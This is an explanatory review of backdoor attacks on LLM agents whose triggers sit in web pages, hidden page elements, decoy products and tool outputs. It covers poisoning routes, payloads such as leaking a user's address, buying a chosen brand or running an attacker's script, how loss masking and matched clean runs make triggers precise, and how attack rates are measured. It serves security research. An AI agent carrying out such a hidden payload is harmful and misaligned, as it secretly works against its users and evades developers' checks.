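# Backdoor triggers in the web pages and tool outputs that LLM agents read

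## How agents read their environment and how a backdoor gets into them

A backdoor trigger in an agent's environment is a piece of text, on a web page or in a search result, a file or a tool's reply, that switches an AI agent from its ordinary behaviour to an action an attacker chose beforehand. The agent is a language model that works in a loop: it picks an action, software carries the action out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. The attacker prepares the switch during training, by tampering with the examples the model learns from. After that the user's request can be entirely innocent, and the agent does its job properly until the right text turns up in something it reads. (Indirect prompt injection is a different attack, in which the page itself carries instructions for the agent to follow.)

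The harm a backdoor can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, trained a shopping agent to buy one sportswear brand when that brand appeared in its search results, even if another product suited the user better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

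### The agent loop, followed through one purchase

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call or a message to the user, which ends the loop. If the model calls a tool, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

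Shopping makes a convenient example, because Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from amazon.com, and backdoor researchers have used it since. One of its requests asks for black-and-blue sneakers that cope with rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. A run on that request might go like this:

| Step | Text that enters the model's input | Who wrote it | Does the user normally see it? |
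|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request for the sneakers | The user | Yes |
| 2 | A thought (the shoes must be waterproof and soft-soled) and a search action | The model | Sometimes |
| 3 | The results page, with product titles and prices | The shop and its sellers | No |
| 4 | A thought and a click on one product | The model | Sometimes |
| 5 | The item page, with description, options and price | The shop and its sellers | No |
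| 6 | A choice of colour and size, then a click on the buy button | The model | Sometimes |
| 7 | A closing message about the purchase | The model | Yes |

The thoughts, as in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), are short passages of reasoning that the model writes between actions and that change nothing in the outside world. The pages returned at steps 3 and 5 are the observations.

All seven rows end up in the same context window, the stretch of text a model can take in for one query. When the model chooses a product at step 4, its input holds the request and the results page in one sequence, and it works out the next step from the whole. Yang and colleagues write this as

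taᵢ ~ π(taᵢ | q, ta₁ … taᵢ₋₁, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

where q is the request, ta a thought together with its action, o an observation, and π the policy, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to possible next steps. The user's words and the shop's words sit on the same side of the bar. Harnesses do label text by its origin, but some training formats blur even that. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, put the page and the user's goal into one and the same user message, and *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) treats tool outputs as the user's turns in a dialogue.

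The environment also supplies far more of the context than the user does. In WebShop, requests average about 16 words and product texts about 263, so after the agent opens two item pages, the user's request is around 3% of the combined request and product text.

A person watching the browser could still miss a trigger, because the page the model reads differs from the page on the screen. WebShop strips its pages down to plain text for the model. Many web agents instead read the accessibility tree. Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, describe this tree as a structured list of the page's elements, each with a number, a type, its text and its properties. An element can be in that list without appearing on the screen. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, placed their trigger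 in a hidden element of this kind.

An observation also stays in the model's input after the step that produced it. Codex sends the accumulated history with every query, so the model still receives text from step 3 at step 6. The harness keeps the full history until it passes a length limit, then replaces it with a shorter version.

### From recorded runs to trained agents

A trajectory is the record of one run in order: request, thoughts, actions and observations. The table above is a trajectory in miniature. Developers collect trajectories because they make good teaching material for supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained model practises on examples of the output its developer wants. Each step of the run becomes an example. The input is everything up to that point, and the target is the thought and action that came next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers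 that determine its behaviour, so that the recorded step becomes more probable given that input. (Studies differ on which parts of the record count towards the error that training reduces.)

The training example for step 4 consists of the request, the search and the results page, followed by the click on one product. The model learns from thousands of such examples what to do when it sees a certain kind of page. It learns a backdoor the same way, from examples in which the page contains an unusual string and the click that follows is harmful.

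People supplied some of the early recordings, including more than 1,600 demonstrations collected for WebShop. Collecting recordings this way is slow and expensive. *ReAct* showed an alternative, in which its largest model produced 3,000 trajectories with correct answers and smaller models learned from them. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) calls this the dominant pattern in agent fine-tuning. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) follows it for coding and terminal work, with GLM-4.7 as the teacher and the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the student.

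Developers like to train smaller models on the runs of stronger ones because the strongest models cost money per query and using them means sending the user's data to another company. Lù and Reddy had Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks on six self-hosted websites, kept the 2,322 runs that an automatic judge rated successful, and cut these into 16,353 single-step examples. Training on these examples raised the share of tasks that a student model with 9 billion weights completed on the WebArena benchmark from 31.0% to 41.5%, compared with 51.2% for its teacher.

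The researchers controlled those six sites. Logeswaran and colleagues instead ran their teachers on the live web, with tasks based on a list of 1,000 popular websites, and collected 150,000 trajectories containing about a million steps. That is too many to read by hand, so an automatic filter compares the page a run has reached with the task's requirements (the right city, the right dates) and keeps the usable opening part of runs that later went wrong. About 16,000 runs succeeded completely and some 65,000 had a usable part. Because this kind of filter checks for progress on the task, it doesn't penalize an extra, unrequested action as long as the resulting page meets the requirements.

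### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training but shows only when a particular condition appears in its context. The condition, usually a string, is the trigger, and the action the attacker wants is the payload. In the sneaker run, the trigger could be a phrase in the product description at step 5, and the payload could be an extra tool call that sends the user's address to a stranger's server. The agent then buys the sneakers as planned. Because its closing message is true and the shoes arrive, the user has no reason to investigate.

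Backdoor attacks predate language agents and began with image classifiers, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Gu and colleagues showed in *BadNets* (journal version 2019) that a network could behave normally on clean pictures but give the output an attacker chose on pictures with a hidden mark. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues extended the attack to pretrained language models, using text instead of a visual mark.

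Boisvert and colleagues examine three ways an attacker can plant a backdoor through an agent's training, each requiring a very different level of access. In the first, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies trajectories in which the trigger precedes the payload. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor, and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. The third, which they call environment poisoning, requires no contact with the developer. The attacker alters pages or tools that a teacher uses while collecting runs, so that the teacher records the harmful action. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats environment poisoning as a shift away from direct tampering with data.

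Hu and colleagues look at an earlier stage, the web text on which a model trains before anyone turns it into an agent. Users who do no training themselves can also end up with a backdoored agent. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, point out that the cost of building a good specialised agent pushes people towards ready-made ones, whose trainers had full control over what went into them.

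Whatever the route, the attacker is aiming for the same result. Boisvert and colleagues define it as a policy with two cases:

π(o) = π†(o) if t ∈ o

π(o) = π\*(o) otherwise

Here o is what the agent observes, t is the trigger, π† is the malicious policy and π\* is the normal policy, which carries out the user's task correctly. t ∈ o means that the trigger occurs somewhere in the observation. Boisvert and colleagues let o include instructions as well as pages and tool outputs, so their definition also covers a trigger that the user types. For a trigger in the environment, the relevant part of o is the text that pages and tools return. Because earlier observations remain in the context, the agent can keep following π† for the rest of a run once the trigger has appeared.

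This definition is a target that no trained network meets perfectly, and the usual measurements show how far a model falls short of it.

### Measuring a backdoor

Attack success rate is the share of triggered runs in which the agent carries out the payload. False-trigger rate is the share of runs without the full trigger in which the payload appears anyway. Huang and colleagues write these as P(payload | trigger) and P(payload | no trigger), which equal 1 and 0 under the attacker's ideal policy. The triggers in their experiments are in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in web pages or tool outputs. Poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the backdoor, and it measures the attacker's effort.

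Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent on 2,000 recorded runs, 40 of which carry the backdoor, for a poison rate of 2%. Testers then give the agent 200 shopping tasks with the trigger on one of the pages, and it carries out the payload in 170 of them, an attack success rate of 85%. On 1,000 tasks without the trigger, it carries out the payload twice, a false-trigger rate of 0.2%. At that rate, an agent that handles 50,000 runs a month would misfire about 100 times, and someone could notice each misfire.

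Published poison rates are hard to compare because their denominators differ. For one attack, Yang and colleagues report that 50 poisoned runs made up 2.6% of the entire training set and 12.5% of the shopping examples in it. Boisvert and colleagues count single pairs of page and action in their web experiments rather than whole runs. The 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiments refers to a corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so it amounts to 100 million tokens of poison. Li and colleagues poisoned half of their training data to test a defence against a very strong attacker.

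Hu and colleagues report a headline attack success rate of 92.7%, counting a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the payload. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. That is fair, but 92.7% is not the success rate for a single run. An agent that produced the payload in 7% of independent attempts would score about 90% by this count.

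Some payloads occur without any attack. In Yang and colleagues' shopping test, models trained without poisoned data bought the target brand in 7% to 9% of runs, since someone shopping normally would sometimes choose it too. A payload like leaking an address should have a rate close to zero without an attack.

A false-trigger rate is more informative when the trigger-free test inputs closely resemble triggered ones. Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from their test tasks and found the payload in at most 0.06% of samples. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures the rate on runs that contain only part of a longer trigger. That is a harder test, because the model must not react even though part of the trigger is present.

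Neither rate fully measures whether the agent otherwise works normally, as the second line of the definition requires, so researchers also measure success on ordinary tasks. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so a routine capability check would have given no warning. Other attacks badly damage ordinary performance. In six of the configurations that Huang and colleagues tried, the attack success rate was 100%, but the agent completed only 0% to 8% of its ordinary tasks, and a developer would discard such an agent long before it encountered a trigger.

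## Triggers in observations compared with triggers in the user's request

An attacker who wants to take over the sneaker purchase can put the trigger in the request or in the pages that the shop returns. A trigger in the request works only if the user types it, knowingly or by accident, whereas a seller can set off the backdoor by putting the trigger in a product listing that the agent reads. Yang and colleagues based their 2024 classification on this difference. *AGENTQ* (2026), a study of backdoors that depend on the compression of a model's weights, still describes agent attacks by whether the trigger enters at the query or the observation stage.

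### The definition

In the notation above, a run is the request q followed by ta₁, o₁, ta₂, o₂ and so on until the last step, ta_N. In Yang and colleagues' definition of an observation-trigger attack, the request is one that an innocent user might write, and the attacker does not alter it. The agent behaves normally through step j. The observation oⱼ then contains the trigger, and step j+1 is the first that serves the attacker. j is at least 1 because the agent has read nothing from the environment before its first action.

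In the sneaker run, the results page is o₁. If the trigger is on that page, j = 1 and the first malicious step is the choice of product. If the trigger is in the description on the item page, j = 2, so the agent searches and makes its first click just as a clean agent would.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds runs of this shape to the training data. Let hᵢ stand for all thoughts, actions and observations before step i, and let a dagger mark a step that the attacker wants. Training looks for weights that make the following product as large as possible, on average over the poisoned runs:

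π(ta₁ | q) × … × π(taⱼ | q, hⱼ) × π(ta†ⱼ₊₁ | q, hⱼ₊₁) × … × π(ta†_N | q, h_N)

with j ≥ 1 and the trigger in oⱼ

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to one recorded step. The first j factors could come from a clean run, and they reinforce ordinary behaviour. The factor for step j+1 connects the trigger to the payload, because oⱼ is the most recent item it is conditioned on. Observations appear only to the right of the conditioning bars, so the model learns to respond to pages but not to write them. The pages after the payload also differ from those in a clean run, but the attacker doesn't have to write them, because the shop returns them in response to the agent's different click.

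For a query trigger, the product becomes

π(ta₁ | q†) × … × π(taⱼ | q†, hⱼ) × π(ta†ⱼ₊₁ | q†, hⱼ₊₁) × … × π(ta†_N | q†, h_N)

with j ≥ 0 and the trigger in q†

When the trigger is in the user's request, every factor is conditioned on it. The malicious behaviour can begin with the first action (j = 0) or later (j > 0). Yang and colleagues give the example of a request to delete one file from a directory, where the agent looks around the directory as usual and then deletes everything in it. Malicious behaviour that starts late therefore doesn't prove that the trigger was in an observation, and someone investigating a bad run has to find the text that the behaviour depends on.

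The third type, the thought attack, changes only the agent's intermediate steps and leaves the final answer correct. For example, it can make the agent always use one particular translation tool.

### The first measurement

Yang and colleagues tested triggers in the user's request and in observations on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on AgentInstruct, which contains 1,866 recorded runs, 351 of them in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both backdoors steered the agent toward the same sportswear brand.

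In the query version, the trigger is a request for sneakers. The agent adds the brand to its first search and considers only that brand's shoes. In the observation version, the trigger is the brand's name in the search results. The agent searches normally and buys the brand's shoes whenever the name appears. GPT-4 generated the poisoned runs with extra instructions to favour the brand. The researchers selected runs that followed the attack and still earned a decent purchase score, then added between 5 and 50 of them to the training data. They tested each version on 100 requests, all for sneakers.

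| Poisoned runs added | Share of shopping runs in training | Success, query trigger | Success, observation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

In the top row, the query column starts at 0% because a clean agent has no reason to add a brand to a search when the user hasn't named one. The observation column starts higher because clean agents sometimes buy the brand anyway, as mentioned earlier. The 9% is for the model trained on the original data, and the 7% is for a second clean model whose training data also included 50 ordinary runs on the same requests as the poisoned ones. The backdoor therefore accounts for around 70 points of the 78%. With five poisoned runs, the model bought the brand only 8 to 10 more times in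 100 than the clean models did, a difference chance could produce in a test this small.

Yang and colleagues also filtered the test requests. They kept only those for which a normal search brings up the brand, since the attack can't succeed otherwise. They also tried to exclude requests for which a clean model would have picked the brand, but apparently missed some, given the 7% and 9%. The 78% is therefore the success rate when the trigger appears. If the brand appeared in half of all sneaker searches, the backdoor would succeed in about 39% of sneaker purchases. The query trigger needs no correction because every request for sneakers contains it.

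Yang and colleagues conclude from the lower numbers in the last column that a trigger in an observation is harder for a model to notice and act on. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the brand's name is a few words in a page full of other products, whereas the request is short and the agent has to attend to it anyway. But the two columns differ in more than the trigger's location. With the query backdoor, the agent only has to learn to add a word to the first search, and the results page then largely determines what it picks, while with the observation backdoor it has to choose against the user's interest from a mixed list. The test requests also differ somewhat, because of the filter.

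The gap is also uneven, at 3 points with 10 poisoned runs and 33 points with 30. When Yang and colleagues widened both triggers to cover more of the brand's goods, such as shirts and boots, the observation backdoor succeeded in 61% of runs and the query backdoor in 68%. When they instead mixed about 3,800 general chat examples into the training data, the figures were 64% and 99%. They took this as a sign that additional data barely weakens the attack. That is true of the query backdoor, but the observation backdoor's success rate fell by 14 points.

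Observation triggers seemed to disturb the agent's other work less, which is one advantage for the attacker. Yang and colleagues give a sensible reason. A query backdoor that acts at once teaches the model to change its first thought, which can affect unrelated tasks and send the rest of the run in the wrong direction, whereas an observation backdoor leaves the first step alone. With 50 poisoned runs, the observation-triggered model scored higher than the query-triggered one on knowledge-graph questions (17.6 against 12.2), database tasks (26.0% against 23.7%) and shopping requests that had nothing to do with sneakers (65.1 against 60.8). The evidence is thin, however, because the two models tied on household tasks and the query-triggered one was slightly ahead on the remaining two kinds of task. Fifty additional *clean* runs also moved the knowledge-graph score from 18.0 to between 14.2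 and 15.2, so differences of a few points can arise without a backdoor.

Someone who looked closely at the purchases could have noticed a decline in quality. WebShop scores each purchase with a reward between 0 and 1, which Yao and colleagues define as

r = type match × (attributes met + options met + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. A pair of sneakers in the right colour and within the price limit, but neither waterproof nor soft-soled, scores 2/4 = 0.5 if the type matches fully.

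On the sneaker requests, the average reward on a scale of 100 was 64.5 for the original clean model and 40.0 for the one with 50 poisoned observation-trigger runs. The agents completed 86% and 89% of the requests respectively, so a developer who counted only finished orders would have seen nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues say the reward was lower because the brand's best shoe is often worse for the user than the best shoe overall, and because the agent may click back and forth until it runs out of turns if the brand has nothing in the right size or colour.

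Those causes can't explain the whole decline. The second clean model, trained without any poisoned runs, scored only 54.8. The model trained with just five poisoned runs scored 45.2, although it bought the brand only 8 percentage points more often than the original clean model. Those extra purchases could lower the average score by at most 8 points, but it fell by 19. Part of the damage seems to come from retraining a small model on a few more sneaker runs, whatever they contain.

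### Hidden buttons and decoy products

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between active and passive attacks. In an active attack, the attacker has access to someone else's agent and types the trigger into its input. In a passive attack, the attacker has no such access and places the trigger in the agent's environment. These categories nearly match query and observation triggers, but they also specify that the attacker supplies the trigger. Yang and colleagues' query trigger doesn't need an attacker to type it, because ordinary users often ask for sneakers.

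Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, ChatGLM3-6B and two sizes of AgentLM (itself based on Llama 2), with two methods that update only a small part of the weights. They tried one active and two passive attacks:

| Task | Place of the trigger | Payload | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A phrase in the user's command | Download and run the attacker's script | 85–100% |
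| Web navigation | A button in the page's code that a visitor cannot see | Click the button | 91–100% |
| Web shopping | A decoy product among the search results | Buy the decoy | 94–100% |

The ranges cover all six combinations of model and fine-tuning method. Models without the poisoned fine-tuning never carried out a payload.

Wang and colleagues' payloads are cruder than Yang and colleagues' preference for a brand. In their shopping example, the user wants an earpiece for under 130 dollars, but the agent buys a decoy listed at 10,000 dollars and forgets the request. In the web navigation test, the hidden button does nothing, so the page doesn't change and the agent keeps clicking it. The agent even says in its recorded thoughts that it has detected the trigger. Real attackers would hardly want any of this, although it makes successful attacks easy to count.

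Wang and colleagues report that the payload appeared in 0% of trigger-free runs on all three tasks. This is informative for the operating-system task, because the agent could have run the script at any time. In the other two tasks, the trigger is also what the agent is supposed to click or buy, so the payload is impossible without it. The brand in Yang and colleagues' attack is likewise both trigger and target. A payload such as sending the user's address to a stranger is a better test, because the agent can do this at every step, with or without the trigger.

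The success rates also depend on heavy poisoning. In their main runs, Wang and colleagues poisoned 50% of the training data, compared with 12.5% of the shopping runs in Yang and colleagues' heaviest attack. They describe the backdoor data as small, which is true in absolute terms, since it is at most 500 samples. An attacker could not add such a large share to another developer's dataset unnoticed. Poisoning on this scale is more plausible for the attacker Wang and colleagues have in mind, who trains the model privately and then publishes the weights.

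The exact effect of using less poisoned data is hard to determine. Wang and colleagues also compare poison rates of 20%, 60% and 100% on ChatGLM3-6B, but the results for 100% are identical to those from the main runs, which supposedly used 50%. Perhaps "100%" means all the poisoned data they had prepared, in which case the true share in the lowest setting was below 20%.

At the lowest rate, however, one of the two fine-tuning methods produced results that disagree with those of Yang and colleagues. The triggers in observations were easier to learn, with 86% success for the decoy product and 91% for the hidden button, compared with 35% for the trigger in the user's command. With the other method, all three attacks reached 100%. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive. But the hidden button and the decoy are unusual elements with no other role on a page, and each calls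 for one fixed click, while a brand name is an ordinary word that also occurs in clean runs. This suggests that how distinctive a trigger is may matter at least as much as where it appears.

Both experiments date from 2024 and used models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, which were small even then. Later attacks have also succeeded. Boisvert and colleagues made newer models leak user data in more than 80% of tasks, and *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 96.2% for coding agents with the trigger in a tool's output.

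### Cases that strain the definition

Because the request and the observations share one context window, it can be hard to tell them apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) offers a helpful notation, in which the switch between normal and malicious behaviour is a function T(x, e, m, h) that equals 1 when the trigger condition holds. Here x is the current conversational input, e is the state of the environment, m is persistent memory or configuration, and h is the harness. A pure observation trigger depends only on e. This suggests a practical check, which is to change only what pages and tools return and see whether the behaviour switches.

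In Wang and colleagues' web navigation task, the page's code, the user's task and a list of earlier clicks all reach the model in one message labelled as the user's. Going by that label, the hidden button would be a query trigger. The condition j ≥ 1 is also a problem, because it assumes that the agent starts with nothing from the environment in view, and many web agents start on a page that is already open. Classifying triggers by who wrote the text solves both problems. Text from the page is then an observation whatever its label, and a page that is open at the start counts as an observation o₀ that precedes the first action.

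A query trigger can also arrive after the run has started. In their notation for coding agents, Syros and colleagues separate the user's first message from the later ones, which are mostly tool results. They mention that a later message can also come from a person who steps in during the run, but they leave that case aside. A trigger in such a message is still a query trigger. Boisvert and colleagues' broader definition avoids the need to sort triggers this way, but it doesn't distinguish a trigger that a stranger can place from one that only the user can type.

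**The user names the brand and the page shows it too.** If the payload appears in such a run, either text could be responsible, or the model may need both. If the user asked for that brand, buying it is also simply good service. Only runs in which the two texts come apart can tell the possibilities from one another:

| Brand in the request | Brand on the page | Query trigger | Observation trigger | Trigger that needs both |
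|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Payload | Payload | Payload |
| Yes | No | Payload | Normal | Normal |
| No | Yes | Normal | Payload | Normal |
| No | No | Normal | Normal | Normal |

This assumes that the agent can still carry out the payload when the brand is missing from the page, as it could if the payload were leaking an address. WebShop complicates testing further because it repeats the user's instruction on every page it returns, so a tester who searches the observations for the brand's name will find it whenever the user typed it.

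*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes attacks of the kind in the last column, which require one condition in the user's goal and another in the interaction. The chained triggers of Qiu and colleagues have their first part in the request and their later parts in observations. By contrast, *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025), which concerns agents that operate a phone's screen, uses a plain query trigger in its basic formula, where the trigger is added to the user's goal.

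If the shop can stop the payload by changing its page while the request stays fixed, the trigger is in the observation. This holds even when the request makes the page predictable, though one could then call the request the real trigger. For example, WebShop's search engine is deterministic, so the same search always returns the same products. If a request leads every normal agent to the same search, the request already determines whether the trigger will appear.

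Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite pass this check. All of their poisoned runs and attack test requests concern sneakers, and their filter guarantees that the brand appears in the results. Their model may have learned to buy the brand whenever it is on the page, or only when the user also wants sneakers. Removing the brand from the page can't distinguish between these, because the model then can't buy the brand at all. A test could distinguish them by using requests for another product, such as shirts, whose results include the brand's shirts. Yang and colleagues did count brand purchases on 200 requests unrelated to sneakers, but they list the results only for the query-triggered models, which bought the brand in at most 1% of runs, always when the user wanted some other kind of shoe. Their experiment with a wider range of goods doesn't help either, because they trained that model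 on the wider range.

If a backdoor requires a certain topic in the user's request as well as a trigger on the page, the attacker will miss most of the agents that visit the page. *AgentRAE* (2026), which studies phone agents and triggers in notifications, uses a stricter definition, in which the agent must take the target action after the trigger regardless of the user's instruction.

A user's ownership of a file is not enough to determine whether a trigger in it belongs to the user's request or to the agent's observations. In Claude Code, a coding agent, users can write standing instructions into project files. According to Anthropic, the harness reads the files in and above the working directory at the start of a session and passes them to the model as a user message. It loads files of the same kind in subdirectories only later, when the agent reads something there. Depending on the folder,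 the same sentence can therefore reach the model before it takes any action or as a result of one. The user also may not have written, or even read, some lines of the main file, because Anthropic advises teams to share it through their code repository.

It makes most sense to classify a trigger by how it reaches the agent. If the agent opens a file that contains the trigger, it is an observation trigger, even if the file is on the user's own disk. If the harness loads the file in advance, the trigger is not in an observation or, strictly, in the request. It belongs with the triggers that Huang and colleagues placed in the system prompt, where the harness records the user's location and network address. A particular value in one of those fields activates the backdoor, though nobody typed it and no page returned it. Some of their other triggers are query triggers without a fixed string, such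 as a request in a certain language.

**The agent wrote the trigger itself.** In the formulas above, hᵢ includes the agent's earlier thoughts as well as its observations, so a model can learn to react to its own words. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such an attack in *DarkMind*. Its trigger appears in the model's reasoning, for example as a certain arithmetic operator, and the user's question is unchanged. They planted it through the instruction template of a customised chatbot, without training, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, but the definition doesn't rule out a trained version. A trigger in the agent's own reasoning is not an observation trigger, because no page or tool supplied it.

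Often, though, the agent's text comes from something it read. An agent may copy a phrase from a web page into its plan and act on it two steps later. The coding agents of Syros and colleagues learned to write an acknowledgement of the trigger just before the payload. In both cases the trigger came from the observation, and the agent would not have written the text without it.

Saved notes are the most awkward variant. Claude Code can keep notes that the model writes for itself, and Anthropic states that the harness loads them at the start of every conversation. If one of these notes contains a string from a malicious page, the string can activate a backdoor weeks later, in a session where the agent never visits that page. In that session the trigger comes from memory (Matsuoka's m) and appears in no observation, although it was still the page's author who planted it.

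*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this kind of carry-over and classifies attacks by whether the tampering begins in the agent's planning, memory or tools. Plans, retrieved memories and tool results all go back into the context, so text that enters through one part can influence the others. The classification is useful for following a trigger through a run, but it covers more than trained backdoors, because it includes attacks that alter what closed commercial models read. It can also obscure where a trigger first appeared. *BackdoorAgent* lists *BadAgent* as an attack on planning alone, although two of *BadAgent*'s three triggers are in web pages.

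## How training ties an observed string to an action

Fine-tuning usually trains an agent to respond to pages but not to generate their text, which is enough for the agent to learn a string on a page as a trigger. If the attacker is careless, the same training can produce a backdoor that also activates on pages without the string, and preventing this takes extra work.

### Text the model reads but doesn't learn to write

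During supervised fine-tuning, the training software goes through a recorded run and computes the probability the model assigns to each token, given everything before it. Each token y adds −log p(y | earlier text) to the loss. This amount is close to zero if the probability is near 1 and large if the probability is low. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

Most developers count only the tokens that the agent itself wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, sets out the convention: thoughts, tool calls and the final answer count towards the loss, while tool results and retrieved passages don't. Engineers call this loss masking. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the loss in a form that covers both the convention and its alternative:

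L = −(Σ_A log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) + λ Σ_O log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)) / (|A| + λ|O|)

A is the set of positions where the agent wrote the token, and O is the set where the environment wrote it. By convention, λ = 0, which removes the second sum.

One purpose of the mask is to keep the model from memorising what its environment returns. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on training agents to query databases, explains that without a mask the model would learn to reproduce the rows its queries return. But the masked rows stay in the model's input because later steps depend on them.

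An error in the next action therefore still changes how the model processes the page. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, trace this signal back through a run. A masked token affects the weights only through later tokens that count toward the loss, mostly those of the next action, which has the page in its immediate context. The signal from the final answer passes through all the steps in between and arrives much weaker. Su and colleagues consider this a defect because agents learn to use a page to choose the next tool call but neglect what it contributes to the final answer. The same imbalance helps an attacker whose payload directly follows the trigger.

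Zhang and colleagues tried the alternative, λ = 1, on 50,000 terminal runs in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. The models did about as well as conventionally trained ones at first. After reinforcement learning, the smaller one solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on a single attempt, against 5.6% with the usual mask. They didn't study backdoors, but a model trained this way on poisoned runs would learn to write the trigger as well as react to it. That might help a defender, who could try to get the model to write it out.

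Pretraining ordinarily has no such mask, and it can also create the link in another way. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents state the rule in ordinary prose instead of showing an agent reacting to a trigger, and the model later acts on that rule.

### One clean run and one poisoned run

Suppose a developer has two recordings of the sneaker purchase. They are identical up to the item page, where one description contains an odd string:

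| Part of the run | Clean recording | Poisoned recording | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Waterproof sneakers under 90 dollars | The same | No |
| Search and first click | Ordinary | The same | Yes |
| Item page | Description, options, price | The same, plus the string | No |
| Next action | Choose size and colour | Send the user's address to a stranger | Yes |

Both recordings train the model on the same search and first click. At the next action, the inputs are almost identical but the targets differ. If the model ignores the string, the best it can do is give each action a probability of 50%, for a combined loss of 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. Using the string can reduce the loss almost to zero, so training favours weights that detect it, even though the model never has to predict any of its characters.

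A model with only two adjustable numbers makes the process visible. Let p be the probability of the payload, and let x be 1 if the string is on the page and 0 if it isn't:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·x

Here b stands for everything the two pages have in common, and w for the string. Start with b = −4 and w = 0, so that the payload has a probability of about 2% on either page. The poisoned recording raises b and w by equal amounts, because both contributed to a prediction that was too low. The clean recording has x = 0, so it can't change w at all. It can only push b back down. Plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the loss, gives these results:

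| Payload probability with the string | Without the string, after training on the poisoned run alone | Without the string, after training on both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before training) | 2% | 2% |
| 95% | 37% | 8% |
| 99% | 57% | 1.5% |

Training on the poisoned run alone makes the payload likely on every page. Adding the clean run makes the payload depend on w, and its probability on the clean page keeps falling as training continues. A real model has billions of weights and a real page has thousands of other words, but the difficulty is the same, because training can tie the payload to anything the poisoned pages have in common.

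### The shortcut problem

Syros and colleagues suspected that their coding agents would take such a shortcut and associate the payload with tool results in general. They therefore paired every poisoned run with the clean run it came from, which they call a counterfactual. It has the same history but no trigger or payload. In both runs, the loss covers only what follows the observation that does or doesn't contain the trigger, so the pair teaches the model where the two runs should diverge.

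They hypothesize that these pairs make the condition more precise, but they never trained a version without them, so their low false-trigger rates don't prove that the pairs were responsible. The best direct evidence is older and concerns single prompts. The trigger in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) consists of several words in different parts of the prompt. When the training data contained too few examples with only some of the words, the model often reacted to an incomplete trigger. In one setting with a poison rate of 10%, it did so every time.

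In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained software agents on 2,345 matched pairs. After the developer's later training, the agents produced the payload on none of 100 test inputs without the trigger. In a separate experiment, they continued training a backdoored model but removed the part of the loss that rewards normal behaviour on clean runs, and the model then produced the payload on 87% of trigger-free inputs. This is weaker evidence for the importance of that part than it seems, because a variant that kept it but removed a different part produced the payload on 99%.

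Some attackers get matched runs with little extra work. For their web experiments, Boisvert and colleagues copied clean pairs of page and action, put the trigger into the copy and replaced its action. If the originals stayed in the dataset, as the word "duplicating" suggests, every poisoned example had a matching clean one.

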